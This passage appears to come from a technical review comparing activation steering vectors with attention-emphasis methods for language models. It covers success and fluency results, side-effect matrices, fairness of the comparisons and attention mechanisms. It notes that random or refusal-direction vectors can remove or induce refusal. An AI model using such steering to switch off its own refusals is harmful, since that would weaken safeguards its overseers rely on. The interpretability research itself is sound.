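| Linear | 0.270 | 0.580 | 0.590 | 0.480 | 0.662 |
| PCAct (recalculated) | 0.040 | 0.315 | 0.535 | 0.280 | 0.006 |
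| PCDiff (recalculated) | 0.050 | 0.585 | 0.520 | 0.300 | 0.169 |
| Projection | 0.047 | 0.230 | 0.570 | 0.400 | 0.412 |
| PASTA | 0.823 | 0.885 | 0.560 | 0.580 | 0.000 |
| SpotLight | 0.927 | 0.790 | 0.580 | 0.580 | 0.025 |
| InstABoost | 0.880 | 0.925 | 0.625 | 0.620 | 0.594 |

The results are clearest on the emotion tasks, where all three emphasis methods beat the instruction alone by more than the margin of error, which is about 0.05 or less for each figure. SpotLight's lead over InstABoost is small enough to be due to chance.

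DiffMean's success rate varied widely between emotions. It was the best method for joy, at 0.90, compared with 0.66 for InstABoost and 0.38 for the instruction alone. For surprise it reached only 0.06, while the instruction reached 1.00. Without surprise, DiffMean averages 0.62 and the instruction 0.63. The general claim that prompting beats vectors on emotions therefore depends heavily on the results for surprise.

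Elsewhere, emphasis helped little or not at all. On the persona tasks, InstABoost beat the instruction alone by about 13 answers in 200. On question answering, it only matched the instruction alone, and PASTA and SpotLight scored lower. This is unsurprising, since an instruction to give the correct answer contains no information about what that answer is. On toxicity, all three methods scored slightly below the instruction alone.

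Guardieiro and colleagues stress that InstABoost consistently improves on the instruction alone and never harms its performance. The toxicity score slightly contradicts this (0.62 against 0.64). Part of the consistency may also come from the search range, which includes a multiplier of 1. That setting leaves attention unchanged, so tuning can choose it whenever boosting hurts performance on the validation prompts. PASTA had no such fallback because it always ran at full strength.

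A random vector scored highest on loss of refusal. Many kinds of disturbance can stop a model from refusing, so success on this measure is poor evidence that a method steers precisely. The toxicity measure has the same weakness to a lesser degree, since a random vector succeeded in 31 per cent of cases, more often than DiffMean. A random vector had no success on the emotion tasks, so those scores are much easier to interpret.

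The check on Gemma-7B supports the main result for emotions. The averages below come from the paper's results for single tasks.

| Method | Emotion | AI persona | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.03 | 0.16 | 0.21 |
| Instruction alone | 0.89 | 0.46 | 0.59 |
| Linear vector | 0.18 | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| PASTA | 0.96 | 0.54 | 0.56 |
| SpotLight | 0.93 | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| InstABoost | 0.99 | 0.60 | 0.54 |

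On Gemma, the Linear vector slightly beat the instruction on the persona tasks, and InstABoost's lead on those tasks came mostly from one of them, open questions about wealth. For open questions about power, InstABoost scored 0.34, while PASTA and the Linear vector both scored 0.58. On TruthfulQA, the unsteered model and every method scored exactly 0.47. The most likely explanation is that Gemma chose the same option letter regardless of the intervention, in which case this task can't distinguish between the methods.

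### Fluency collapse and loss of relevance

Success rates don't measure how well an answer reads. Guardieiro and colleagues found that strong steering vectors and strong attention emphasis tend to make answers worse in different ways.

When asked how it defined art, the model steered with the DiffMean sadness vector at a strength of 0.4 gave an on-topic answer that scored 1 for fluency and 2 for relevance. At 0.6, it rambled about a sense of loss that was a sense of grief that was a sense of sorrow, and both scores fell to 0. A small increase in strength can therefore make a usable vector ruin the output. SpotLight's over-focused answer to the same question was just as useless but still readable. An emotion classifier might pass both answers, since it could count a string of words about grief as sad.

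According to the paper, emphasis preserves fluency. On average over the six emotions on Llama, at the tuned settings, this is true of PASTA and InstABoost but less true of SpotLight.

| Method | Success | Fluency (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.04 | 1.90 |
| Instruction alone | 0.69 | 1.76 |
| DiffMean | 0.53 | 1.20 |
| Linear | 0.27 | 1.00 |
| PASTA | 0.82 | 1.81 |
| SpotLight | 0.93 | 1.42 |
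| InstABoost | 0.88 | 1.74 |

SpotLight succeeded more often than InstABoost, but its output was noticeably less fluent, with fluency scores as low as 1.04 for sadness. InstABoost is the better choice for most uses on these tasks.

The researchers required a fluency of at least 1 during validation, but some vectors fell below that on the test prompts. DiffMean's fluency for surprise was 0.20, and four other combinations of vector and task scored below 0.6. For these tasks, the paper compares InstABoost with a vector that produced broken text. A weaker setting would have been more readable, but it might not have produced surprise.

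Relevance is harder to judge because the paper plots it against steering strength but doesn't tabulate it at the tuned settings. The sample answers suggest that any of the methods can produce irrelevant answers. When the question is about the world's longest river, the plain sadness instruction produces an answer that includes sighs but still names the Nile. With InstABoost, the answer is about everything the world has lost, and the printed part never names the river. When the question is who painted the Mona Lisa, the joy vector produces a cheerful reply from a self-described bot that it didn't paint it. The samples may not be fully reliable, because in at least one set the printed question is about the Land of the Rising Sun but the unsteered answer is about the Taj Mahal.

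Independent evidence also shows that steering vectors can make answers less relevant. Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, steered Llama 3.1 8B towards 50 behaviours and had GPT-4.1 score the answers from 0 to 100. Average relevance was 44.0 with steering, compared with 78.6 and 82.4 for two prompting baselines. Coherence was 49.3, compared with about 88. They tried coefficients up to 20, at which both scores approached zero, and they don't say which coefficients the averages include, so the figures may overstate the loss at a sensible strength. The drop in relevance is still clear enough to reject a simple rule that vectors harm only fluency and emphasis harms only relevance.

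### Was the comparison fair?

The biggest problem with the comparison is that the model received an instruction with the emphasis methods but not with the vectors. InstABoost's score therefore combines the effects of the instruction and the boost. On the emotion tasks, the instruction alone raised the success rate from 0.04 to 0.69, and the boost added another 0.19. DiffMean added 0.48 to the same 0.04 baseline, so its final success rate was lower than InstABoost's even though it added more than the boost did.

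A like-for-like comparison would have added the vector to a prompt that already contained the instruction, but Guardieiro and colleagues don't report that combination. It could have worked better than either alone, or it could have made the model exaggerate the behavior to the point of parody. Either way, it makes sense for a user who can write the instruction to do that first. But the results don't show whether boosting attention is a better intervention than adding a vector.

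Steering vectors have the advantage when a behaviour is easier to demonstrate with examples than to describe. The test couldn't show this because a short instruction described the goal well in all 15 tasks.

Several of the baselines were also weak. Projection removes a direction, which may suppress a behaviour but is unlikely to create one, so it was poorly suited to the emotion and persona tasks. It did best on tasks that called for suppressing a behaviour, and was the strongest vector method for toxicity on Gemma. PCAct uses only the positive examples, so it picks up whatever varies most among them, whether or not this is related to the behaviour.

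PCAct and PCDiff steer with principal components, whose signs are arbitrary, but the tuning range contained only positive strengths. Unless the researchers fixed the signs separately, some of these vectors pointed away from the target. Gemma's results for PCDiff seem consistent with this, with a success rate of 0.98 for disgust and at most 0.04 for each of the other five emotions.

The same range of strengths can also produce interventions of different sizes, depending on the vector. A principal component normally has a length of 1, but the length of a DiffMean vector depends on how far apart the examples are, so a strength of 0.5 could make a much larger change with one vector than with the other. DiffMean's persona score of 0.015 is especially suspicious because it is well below the unsteered model's 0.160. The vector seems to have pushed the model away from the trait it was built from.

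The restriction to middle layers probably mattered less, at least for Llama. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, scanned every layer of four models for seven behaviours and chose layers 12 to 16 in the closely related Llama 3.1 8B. A search of layers 13 to 18 covers most of those. But in Qwen2.5-7B the best layers were 17 to 19 of 28, which a search of the middle fifth would have missed, so the search range would need checking before use on another model.

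Guardieiro and colleagues also developed one of the competing methods. Both models are small and date from 2024. The earlier version of their paper, titled *Instruction Following by Boosting Attention of Large Language Models*, gave InstABoost success rates of 0.89 and 0.67 on the two refusal datasets, while the later version gives 0.64 and 0.52 for the same model. These changes are larger than many of the differences between methods, though they don't mean that either set of figures is wrong.

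The results are good evidence that a moderate boost in attention makes an instruction more effective for tone and persona, but weak evidence about how emphasis compares with steering vectors.

### Variation from one input to the next

As with a knockout, an average success rate can hide the inputs on which steering made the answer worse. *Analyzing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (Tan and colleagues, 2024) focuses on this variation. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) summarises their finding that steering often helped on average but did nothing, or the opposite of what the user wanted, on some inputs. Reliability also differed a lot between behaviours, and some remained unsteerable even when the researchers tried every layer and many strengths.

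Braun tried to explain the differences using 36 sets of two-option questions on Llama 2 7B Chat, a model that was already old at the time. Two properties of the training examples predicted which vectors would work reliably. Each pair of examples gives its own difference vector, and steering was more reliable when these vectors pointed in similar directions. Steering also worked better when the positive and negative examples overlapped less along the steering direction. Both properties take little compute to measure before steering, which makes them a useful first check.

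Bas and Novak seem to contradict the second finding. Across their 50 behaviours, the gap between the averages of positive and negative examples had no relation to how well steering worked (a correlation of −0.05). However, how well the two groups separate also depends on how widely each is scattered, which this gap doesn't measure. Their performance measure may also average over coefficients that were far too strong. Braun's measure is more sensible, though it hasn't yet been shown to work on newer models and free text.

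The results also depend on the type of behaviour. The scores below, from Bas and Novak, measure how strongly each answer expressed the wanted trait, from 0 to 100.

| Type of behaviour | Steering vector | Prompting Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Personality traits | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Undesirable behaviours such as deception | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Character types such as a pirate or a doctor | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures such as Marie Curie | 51.4 | 89.1 |

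Vectors were about as good as prompting at changing a model's disposition but much worse at making it impersonate someone. Bas and Novak suggest that a vector can change the manner of an answer but can't supply the biographical facts needed to imitate Marie Curie. That seems plausible, although they steered only at layer 15, and another layer might have worked better for these targets.

AxBench, a 2025 benchmark by Wu and colleagues, also found that prompting matched or beat steering vectors on a set of synthetic concepts, according to Guardieiro and colleagues. Prompting is therefore a strong baseline for steering vectors, as it is for attention emphasis, and beating only the unsteered model is weak evidence that a vector is useful.

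The papers that introduced PASTA, SpotLight and InstABoost report averages by task or model, not how many individual answers emphasis improved and how many it made worse. Counting these would be easy, because it requires only the answers that the experiments already produced. Until someone publishes the counts, InstABoost's steadier averages are not evidence that it is steadier from one input to the next.

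### Side effects on other behaviours

Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, measured what else changes when a vector changes one behaviour. They drew up a list of 67 behaviours, including conciseness, thoroughness and refusal, and built DiffMean vectors for them in Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B. In each model, 47 to 52 vectors reliably changed their own behaviour. With those, the researchers proceeded as follows:

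1. Find the widest range of strengths at which the text stays intact.
2. For each of 96 prompts, generate four answers at each of five strengths across that range.
3. Have another model score every answer for all 67 behaviours, from 1 to 4.
4. For vector i and behaviour j, fit a straight line to the scores on each prompt and average the slopes. Call the average Mᵢⱼ.
5. Multiply by the width wᵢ of the range:

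Δᵢⱼ = wᵢMᵢⱼ

The result, Δ, is the total change in behaviour j as the strength of vector i goes from one end of its usable range to the other. For example, if conciseness falls by 0.05 per unit of strength and the range is 6 units wide, Δ is −0.3. Ong and colleagues collect these values in what they call a cross-effect matrix, with a row for each vector and a column for each behaviour.

Between a third and a half of the pairs tested showed a statistically significant effect, or 22 to 33 side effects per vector. Most were modest, with a median of 0.20 to 0.25 points on the four-point scale, but some in Gemma-3-4B exceeded a full point. Random vectors changed scores by only about 0.007, so the side effects come from the learned directions and not from disturbing the model in general.

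Many of these effects have a common source. A single pattern, running from elaborate answers to terse ones, accounts for about 64 per cent of the variation in the matrix. A vector for initiative, for instance, also tends to produce more explanation. In Gemma-3-4B it affected 36 other behaviours, while a vector for detecting harmful intent affected nine. Response length accounts for at most 19 per cent of the measured effects, so checking for changes in length is not enough.

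In Gemma-3-4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs of behaviours with significant effects in both directions, the two effects had opposite signs in 18 to 26 per cent of cases.

This undermines the common safety check of computing the cosine similarity between a new vector and the vector for a behaviour such as refusal. The similarity between two vectors is the same whichever one is used to steer, so it can't predict effects that differ. Across all behaviours, the best version of the check explained at most 23 per cent of the variation. Similarity to the refusal vector showed no positive correlation with the measured effect on refusal, so a low value doesn't show that a new vector will leave refusal unchanged. Ong and colleagues' own method, which estimates how a vector propagates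 to later layers, correctly predicted whether a flagged side effect would be an increase or a decrease in 68 to 78 per cent of cases. That is accurate enough to help decide what to test, but not to replace testing.

No comparable matrix has been published for the attention-emphasis methods compared here. Guardieiro and colleagues found that InstABoost has fewer side effects, but they measured only fluency and relevance. Boosting an instruction to be concise could also make answers sound less expert or less cautious, which would not show up in either measure.

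### A limit on lost abilities

Raj took a different approach to side effects, fixing in advance how much ability a user is willing to lose. The study used DiffMean vectors in four models with seven to eight billion parameters. For each of seven behaviours, Raj chose the layer and then looked for the strongest usable setting in each direction, 56 cases in all.

A setting was usable only if it passed on three benchmarks, MMLU, ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag. It passed a benchmark if the lower end of the 95 per cent confidence interval for Raj's estimate of the change in accuracy was no worse than a loss of 1, 3 or 5 percentage points. Raj then froze the settings and tested them once on new questions. A setting survived if it still changed the behaviour and met the limit.

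| Largest loss allowed | Cases with a usable setting | Survived the new questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 24 of 56 | 9 (37.5%) |
| 3 points | 55 of 56 | 40 (72.7%) |
| 5 points | 56 of 56 | 43 (76.8%) |

Across all distinct settings, the vectors raised the average probability of the wanted option by almost the same amount on the validation questions (0.125) and the new ones (0.124). Random vectors of the same length had almost no effect. Settings failed mainly on the benchmarks. At the 1-point limit, 23 of the 24 settings still changed the behaviour, but only nine still met the limit.

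Some of those failures are probably statistical, as Raj acknowledges. Suppose steering changes the outcome on 4 per cent of 1,500 questions, half for better and half for worse. Accuracy stays the same, but the standard error of the change is √(0.04/1,500), or about 0.5 points. The lower end of the interval is therefore about 1 point below zero, so a harmless vector would be right at the limit. Enforcing a 1-point limit requires many more questions.

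Steering that passed the three benchmarks still weakened other abilities. At the 3-point setting, accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell by 10.2 points on average. Each test had only 64 questions, and only 14 of the 56 losses were clear individually, but an average loss of that size is hard to dismiss. Perplexity on ordinary text rose by 6.6 per cent.

The model's answers to two-option questions also did not reliably predict what it would write. Raj had a judge score free answers from 0 to 4 for each behaviour.

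| Behaviour | Steered away | Unsteered | Steered towards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 1.35 | 2.29 | 2.77 |
| Refusal | 2.25 | 2.62 | 2.51 |
| Hallucination | 2.08 | 1.86 | 2.08 |

Only sycophancy changed as intended. Steering towards refusal slightly reduced refusal, and steering away from hallucination increased hallucination. Someone who had tested the hallucination vector only on multiple-choice questions might well have deployed it and made hallucination worse.

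The fluency minimum in the InstABoost paper is the nearest equivalent for emphasis, and Venkateswaran and Contractor's reward-model check serves a similar purpose. Neither sets a limit on lost accuracy and then confirms it on new questions. SpotLight and InstABoost edit every head in every layer, so their effect on arithmetic would be worth measuring.

### A fairer test

A better comparison would separate the instruction from the intervention. It needs at least these conditions:

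| Condition | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Neither instruction nor steering | starting point |
| Instruction alone | what a simple prompt achieves |
| Best of many rewordings | what prompting achieves with equal tuning |
| Instruction with boosted attention | emphasis |
| Vector alone | steering where no instruction is available |
| Instruction with vector | like-for-like comparison with emphasis |
| Instruction with a random vector, or with a boost to unrelated text | effect of disturbance in general |

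The random vector should have the same norm as the steering vector, and the unrelated text should start with about the same attention mass as the instruction.

Every method should be given the same information. One way to do this is to build the steering vector from the instruction, by running the model on the same questions with and without it and taking the average difference in activations. This doesn't necessarily put the vector at a disadvantage, since Braun compared seven kinds of training prompt and found that the resulting vectors pointed in different directions but performed similarly. If labelled examples are available, every method should be able to use them, whether as worked examples in the prompt, to choose which heads to use for emphasis, or to build the steering vector.

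The tuning budget should be equal too. With 60 trials each, a vector could have 12 layers and five strengths, emphasis could have four sets of heads and 15 strengths, and prompting could have 60 wordings. On 200 validation prompts that comes to 12,000 answers per method. Each range should include zero, so that every method can fall back on doing nothing. For vectors, it is best to set the strength relative to the residual stream, as Raj does:

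η = |α| · ‖v‖ / r

Here r is the typical length of the residual stream at that layer, so an η of 0.2 means the added vector is a fifth that long, whichever method produced it.

The earlier procedure for choosing a strength applies here too, with the same limit on lost relevance and accuracy for every method, so that a weak setting of one method isn't compared with an overly strong setting of another. The final test should run on prompts not used for tuning, including some free-form ones, and count the answers that each method improved and those it damaged. It should also score a fixed list of other behaviours, as Ong and colleagues did, with the plain instruction as the baseline, because an instruction has side effects even without boosting.

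The test set has to be large enough to distinguish between good methods. If two methods give different outcomes on 15 per cent of prompts, the standard error of the difference between their success rates is √(0.15/n). That is 5.5 percentage points with 50 prompts, the number Guardieiro and colleagues used for each emotion, so differences of a few points on a single emotion are not worth interpreting. The standard error falls to 2.2 points with 300 prompts and 1.2 with 1,000.

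If an instruction combined with a steering vector performs as well as the same instruction with boosted attention, then InstABoost's lead over vectors came largely from having an instruction in the prompt. If the best rewording of the instruction performs as well as both, most users have no reason to intervene on the model's internals.

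## Why the two kinds of steering have different side effects

Too much attention emphasis tends to crowd out content that the answer needs, while too strong a steering vector tends to make the text incoherent. Much of this difference arises because emphasis first changes how much of each token's value a head passes on, whereas a vector added to the residual stream first changes the values themselves, along with the queries, the keys and the inputs to the MLPs. Vectors also change attention, so the two kinds of failure overlap.

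### Reweighting values and adding to them

Suppose a head's values have two coordinates, one for the person's occupation and one for the output format. The first token has the value (0, 0), "doctor" has (2, 0) and "json" has (0, 2). Their attention weights are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The table shows the head's output before and after two edits.

| Edit | Occupation | Format |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 0.40 |
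| Attention to "json" boosted with a multiplier of 5 | 0.33 | 1.11 |
| (0, 3) added to every value, same weights | 0.60 | 3.40 |

Attention weights are positive and sum to one, so whatever weights a user sets, the output stays inside the triangle whose corners are the three values. The boost strengthens the format but weakens the occupation. Adding (0, 3) doesn't change the occupation, but it raises the format to 3.40, and no attention weights on these tokens could raise it above 2. Later layers may never have received such an output in training.

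The result of adding a vector can stay inside the triangle. Adding (0, 0.7), for example, would raise the format about as much as the boost did, without reducing the occupation content. This may partly explain why a vector can work well at one strength and ruin the text at a slightly higher one.

The triangle limits the output of only one head in the first edited layer. Suppose an MLP neuron in that layer is active only when the format coordinate exceeds 1. It does nothing at 0.40, but at 1.11 it adds something new to the residual stream. The next layer computes its values from that stream, so the triangle moves. Outputs that are each ordinary can also add up to an unusual combination, particularly when a method edits every head. Emphasis therefore starts within the model's usual range but may not stay there.

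### The part of a vector that moves attention

The example assumed that the added vector left the attention weights alone, which it usually doesn't. Write r_q and r_k for the changes that the vector makes to a head's queries and keys. Leaving out the division by √d, the new logit is

(qᵢ + r_q) · (kⱼ + r_k) = qᵢ · kⱼ + qᵢ · r_k + r_q · kⱼ + r_q · r_k

The second and fourth terms are the same for every token j in the row, so the softmax cancels them and only r_q · kⱼ can change the attention weights. *DISCO* (2025), which adds separate vectors to queries, keys and values, also proves that the vector added to the keys has no effect on these weights, while the one added to the queries shifts attention towards tokens whose keys point in a similar direction.

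This cancellation requires every key to change by the same amount. Most current models normalise the residual stream and then rotate each key according to its position, so the cancellation is only approximate for a residual-stream vector. It fails altogether if the user steers only some positions. The term qᵢ · r_k then acts as a bias on the steered tokens alone, and the vector can emphasise or hide them much as a direct edit to the logits would.

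### Focus tokens

Luo and colleagues studied vectors added only to queries. On ordinary prompts averaging about 250 tokens, fewer than 30 tokens held 80 per cent of the attention. They call these tokens the focus set and the rest the tail. Steering often moved attention from the focus set to the tail, especially at higher strengths.

In one of their maths problems, Ashley's pizza costs $15 and she wants to add a tip of one-fifth. The unsteered model correctly gave a total of $18. When steered with a power-seeking vector, the model replied that the problem didn't give the cost of the pizza. The reply was fluent but missed a fact in the prompt, as happens in over-focus.

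Removing every part of the vector that changes one token's logit relative to another's would remove the side effects, but it would also remove the steering, because a query vector can affect attention only by changing these relative logits. Luo and colleagues lost most of the steering effect on TruthfulQA well before that point, when they removed directions that accounted for just 20 per cent of the variation among keys.

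Their method, SKOP, removes less:

1. Run the unsteered model on 4,000 ordinary examples and find each head's focus and tail tokens.
2. Compute the differences between the keys of focus tokens and the keys of tail tokens. Find the few directions that make up 90 per cent of the total size of these differences.
3. Remove the part of the query vector that lies along those directions.
4. Do this only in the 20 per cent of heads where the vector, relative to its length, disturbs the gap between focus and tail most. Use the original vector in the rest.

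For example, suppose two focus tokens have keys (3, 1) and (3, −1), and a tail token has key (0, 0). Adding the steering vector (−1, 1) to the query changes their attention logits by −2, −4 and 0, so attention moves to the tail. The first coordinate accounts for 90 per cent of the squared differences between the focus keys and the tail key, so SKOP removes it from the steering vector, leaving (0, 1). The logits then change by +1, −1 and 0, and attention moves mostly from one focus token to the other. Attention would not move at all if the steering vector had the same dot product with all three keys, but here only the zero vector does.

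The table gives some of the results for Llama-3.1-8B. The residual-stream vector is the kind Panickssery and colleagues introduced. A judge model scored corrigibility from 1 to 4, and the other figures are percentages.

| Method | Corrigibility | TruthfulQA | Instruction following | ARC | HellaSwag | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 1.94 | 46.1 | 26.2 | 66.3 | 70.5 | 75.2 |
| Residual-stream vector | 2.79 | 76.8 | 14.5 | 25.0 | 27.5 | 14.0 |
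| Query vector | 3.22 | 66.1 | 11.5 | 34.2 | 38.3 | 22.5 |
| Query vector with SKOP | 3.19 | 65.9 | 25.0 | 65.0 | 65.2 | 66.6 |

Luo and colleagues report that SKOP cuts the loss on the last four benchmarks by a factor of 5 to 7 and keeps over 95 per cent of the steering effect. The reduction in the table is slightly larger, with the average loss falling from 33 to 4 percentage points, a factor of about eight.

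The size of the improvement depends partly on how bad the baseline was. Luo and colleagues chose each steering strength only to maximise the steering score, then used the same strength on the benchmarks. With the residual-stream vector, accuracy on ARC and HellaSwag fell to about 25 per cent, the same as guessing among four options. Few users would accept a strength that did this, and at a lower strength SKOP would have less damage to prevent.

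The evidence that rerouting causes the damage is fairly good. With SKOP, large losses of attention on the focus set became 3 to 10 times rarer. In the heads where the vector disturbed attention most, the part that SKOP removes caused most of the benchmark loss, while the part it keeps produced most of the steering effect. Switching off the vector in those heads worked less well. It is still unclear which focus tokens matter. The focus set consists of the tokens that receive the most attention, so it will often include the attention sink. SKOP may therefore help by protecting attention to facts such as the price of the pizza, by keeping the sink stable, or both.

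Rerouting also matters more in longer prompts. In a test of one formatting task on one model, Luo and colleagues steered the model to put its answers in quotation marks while it retrieved a fact from a long text. At 1,000 tokens, retrieval was nearly perfect with or without SKOP. At 16,000 tokens, retrieval was 72.6 per cent with the plain query vector and 88.2 per cent with SKOP, compared with 97.8 per cent unsteered. The share of answers in quotation marks was 36.4 per cent with the plain vector and 71.6 per cent with SKOP.

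All of these findings concern steering in query space. Luo and colleagues leave the residual stream to future work.

### Refusal vectors and values

Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026), in *What Drives Representation Steering?*, found that attention weights hardly matter for residual-stream vectors that control refusal. They estimated how much each connection between model components contributed to the steered answer. About a tenth of the connections recovered 85 per cent of the effect, and almost none of the most important ones led into queries or keys.

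To test this, they replaced the attention weights in every layer, at each step of a steered answer, with those from an unsteered run on the same text. In separate runs, they replaced the values in the same way, or removed the vector from the inputs to the values or the MLPs. The table shows the percentage of harmless requests that each model refused when steered towards refusal.

| Run | Gemma 2 2B | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen 3 8B |
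|---|---|---|---|
| Full steering | 100 | 97 | 98 |
| Attention weights frozen | 97 | 86 | 93 |
| Values frozen | 43 | 1 | 51 |
| Vector removed from value inputs | 65 | 11 | 81 |
| Vector removed from MLP inputs | 71 | 47 | 38 |

On average over both steering directions, freezing the attention weights reduced the effect by 8.83 per cent, and freezing the values reduced it by 64 per cent. Removing the vector from the value inputs reduced the effect by 47 per cent, and removing it from the MLP inputs reduced the effect by 45 per cent. These reductions overlap, so they aren't separate shares of the effect.

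Cheng and colleagues also examined what the vector adds through individual heads. For one head in layer 16 of Gemma, this contribution corresponded to words such as "prohibition" and "forbidding". Its direction depends on the vector and the head's trained matrices, not on the prompt. Similarly, adding (0, 3) in the earlier example put format content into the output regardless of which tokens the head attended to.

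### Explaining the disagreement

The most important difference between the two studies is that one adds a vector to the queries and the other adds one to the residual stream. A query vector can act only through attention in the layer where the user adds it, so Luo and colleagues were bound to find that the steering depends on rerouting attention. A residual-stream vector can also act through other parts of the model, and it evidently relies on them to steer refusal.

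The studies also measured different outcomes. Cheng and colleagues tested whether the model still refused, while Luo and colleagues tested whether it could still reason and find facts. Both could be right about the same vector if it produced refusals through values and damaged arithmetic through attention weights. A direct test would steer the residual stream, freeze the attention weights at their unsteered values and measure accuracy on GSM8K. If accuracy recovered and the steered behaviour remained, rerouting would be the cause of the damage, and a user could prevent it without losing the steering.

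The behaviour being steered probably matters too. A model can refuse without using many details from the prompt, but to answer a question about the price of a pizza it has to read a specific number. Cheng and colleagues tested only refusal, at one layer per model, and acknowledge that some findings may not apply to other concepts. The method used to build the vector seems to matter less. In Gemma and Llama, vectors from three training methods had cosine similarities of only 0.10 to 0.42, yet their important connections overlapped by about 90 per cent or more.

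### Hiding a word with a vector

Residual-stream vectors can work through attention when the behaviour depends on which token the model reads. Farahani, Penzkofer and Johansson (2026), in *To Copy or Not to Copy*, studied models whose prompt contradicted what they had learned in training. For instance, a model that has learned that Elkhorn Ridge is in Antarctica is given a prompt that places it in the Americas, and is asked which continent it is on.

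The researchers compared the residual stream at the false answer's token in two kinds of context, one where the sentence was irrelevant to the question and one where it stated the false answer directly. They used the average difference as a vector, which they added at the false answer's token in an early layer of Gemma2-2B. In later layers, attention to that token fell and attention to the subject of the question rose. At the best layer, the model gave the answer from training on 66 per cent of the questions from one dataset, up from almost none. The researchers had kept only questions for which the models could produce both answers.

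The edit's success depended on where the vector was added. Adding it at the subject or at the last token reduced copying but didn't bring back the learned answer. The successful edit works much like knocking out one word, but it has more side effects, because perplexity rose sharply at the strength it needed.

Subtracting the vector made the model copy from the prompt instead. This took a tenth of the strength, worked at any of the three positions and barely affected perplexity, which is why Farahani and colleagues call copying easier to induce than recall. But copying was not more successful, with a best result of 34 per cent on the same dataset. The models had only one to two billion parameters. The attention figures come from whichever head attended most to the token, so they may not describe the other heads. Freezing the attention weights, as in the refusal study, would show whether the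 shift in attention causes the change in the answer or only accompanies it.

### Steering only part of the text

If a vector does some of its damage at every token it steers, steering fewer tokens should reduce the damage. In *Towards Steering without Sacrifice*, Bao, Li and colleagues (2026) trained vectors called PrOSVs to act on only a few prompt tokens, usually the first two and the last two. The model processes those tokens once, and every token it generates afterwards can attend to their altered keys and values in the cache.

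They steered Gemma2-2B with vectors meant to introduce dates and publication details, and compared its attention patterns on a request for a cake recipe. When the vector acted on every token, three of the eight heads in the next layer almost stopped attending to the words of the request and attended mostly to the first token. With the prompt-only vector, the patterns stayed close to the unsteered ones. The comparison covers only one prompt and one concept, but it also shows why attention mass on a focus set can mislead. If the first token belongs to the set, attention that moves to it from the words of the request would count as preserved.

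The accuracy results cover 50 concepts. The table shows accuracy on a short version of GSM8K and how strongly the answers expressed the concept, on a scale from 0 to 2.

| Method | Accuracy, Gemma2-9B | Concept, Gemma2-9B | Accuracy, Qwen2.5-32B | Concept, Qwen2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 93.0% | | 97.0% | |
| Prompt | 88.6% | 1.33 | 93.4% | 1.55 |
| Vector at every token | 8.6% | 0.96 | 6.6% | 1.02 |
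| Vector at four prompt tokens | 68.4% | 0.51 | 78.2% | 1.02 |

On Gemma, the model also expressed the concept less with the prompt-only vector, so some of that vector's advantage may come from weaker steering. Weaker steering is a less likely explanation on Qwen, where the two vectors' concept scores are nearly equal but accuracy is 78.2 per cent with the prompt-only vector and 6.6 per cent with the other. Prompting did better than either vector on both measures. But Bao and colleagues found vectors more resistant than prompting to user requests to avoid the concept.

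Adding a vector at every token affects attention, but it also changes the values and MLP inputs at every step of the answer. A prompt-only vector avoids those changes too, so the accuracy gap doesn't show that attention caused the damage.

### When a steered token can imitate a prompt token

Steering a prompt token resembles adding a word to the prompt, since later positions can attend to the result in both cases. In *One Token Can Be Enough*, Zhu and Zhu (2026) worked out when the two have exactly the same effect on an attention head's output.

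Suppose that, for one query, the last prompt token has an exponentiated logit of 1 and value v_t, and that an added token would have 3 and v_p. A single steered token can stand in for both if its exponentiated logit becomes 4 and its value becomes

v′ = ¼v_t + ¾v_p

The sum of the exponentials and the weighted sum of the values then match those with the extra token, so the head's output is identical. One vector has to make both changes. Zhu and Zhu prove that such a vector exists if some direction in the residual stream changes the token's logit without changing its value.

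The match is exact for the query that the vector was built for. At another position, the two exponentials might be 2 and 1, and the steered token would need different proportions. The match stays exact if the new query differs from the old one only in directions that don't affect the relevant logits. With one steered token and one added token, this condition constrains at most two of the query's dimensions. Each further token can add a constraint, so a long instruction is harder to imitate than a single word, and steering more tokens with the same vector doesn't necessarily help. In OLMo 3 7B, the error grew with the query's distance from the exact match and generally with the number of tokens.

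The proof holds the rest of the context fixed and covers a single layer, without normalisation or position encoding. It explains well how a vector can act like a prompt locally, but it doesn't show that prompting and steering are equivalent over a whole answer.

Zhu and Zhu tested whether existing steering vectors work when applied only at the start. They steered the last prompt token alone, or that token and the next four, then let the model write without further steering. Across four models and five tasks, this often kept much of the control of full steering and did less harm to general accuracy. It also influenced how the model formatted its final answer after long reasoning. Prompting was strong on sentiment, politeness and one of the two formatting tasks, while steering gave more control on safety and the other formatting task.

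Shortening the span usually means raising the strength. To match strength λ at a set S of tokens with strength β at one token j, Zhu and Zhu derive

β = λ · (total attention weight on S) / (attention weight on j)

If 128 tokens receive equal attention and λ is 0.1, then β is 12.8. This value matches the head's output only approximately, because the vector also changes attention. It also may not be the best setting for behaviour, since a close match to full steering may reproduce its side effects too.

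Bao and colleagues warn that vectors made for steering every token can't simply be reused to steer only the prompt. In their experiments the two kinds of vector pointed in quite different directions, with cosine similarities below 0.25. The tasks may explain the disagreement with Zhu and Zhu, who steered broad behaviours such as politeness, while Bao and colleagues tried to insert narrow concepts. Zhu and Zhu also chose a new strength for each span. A user who already has a vector can therefore try it on the last prompt token first, but should retune the strength.
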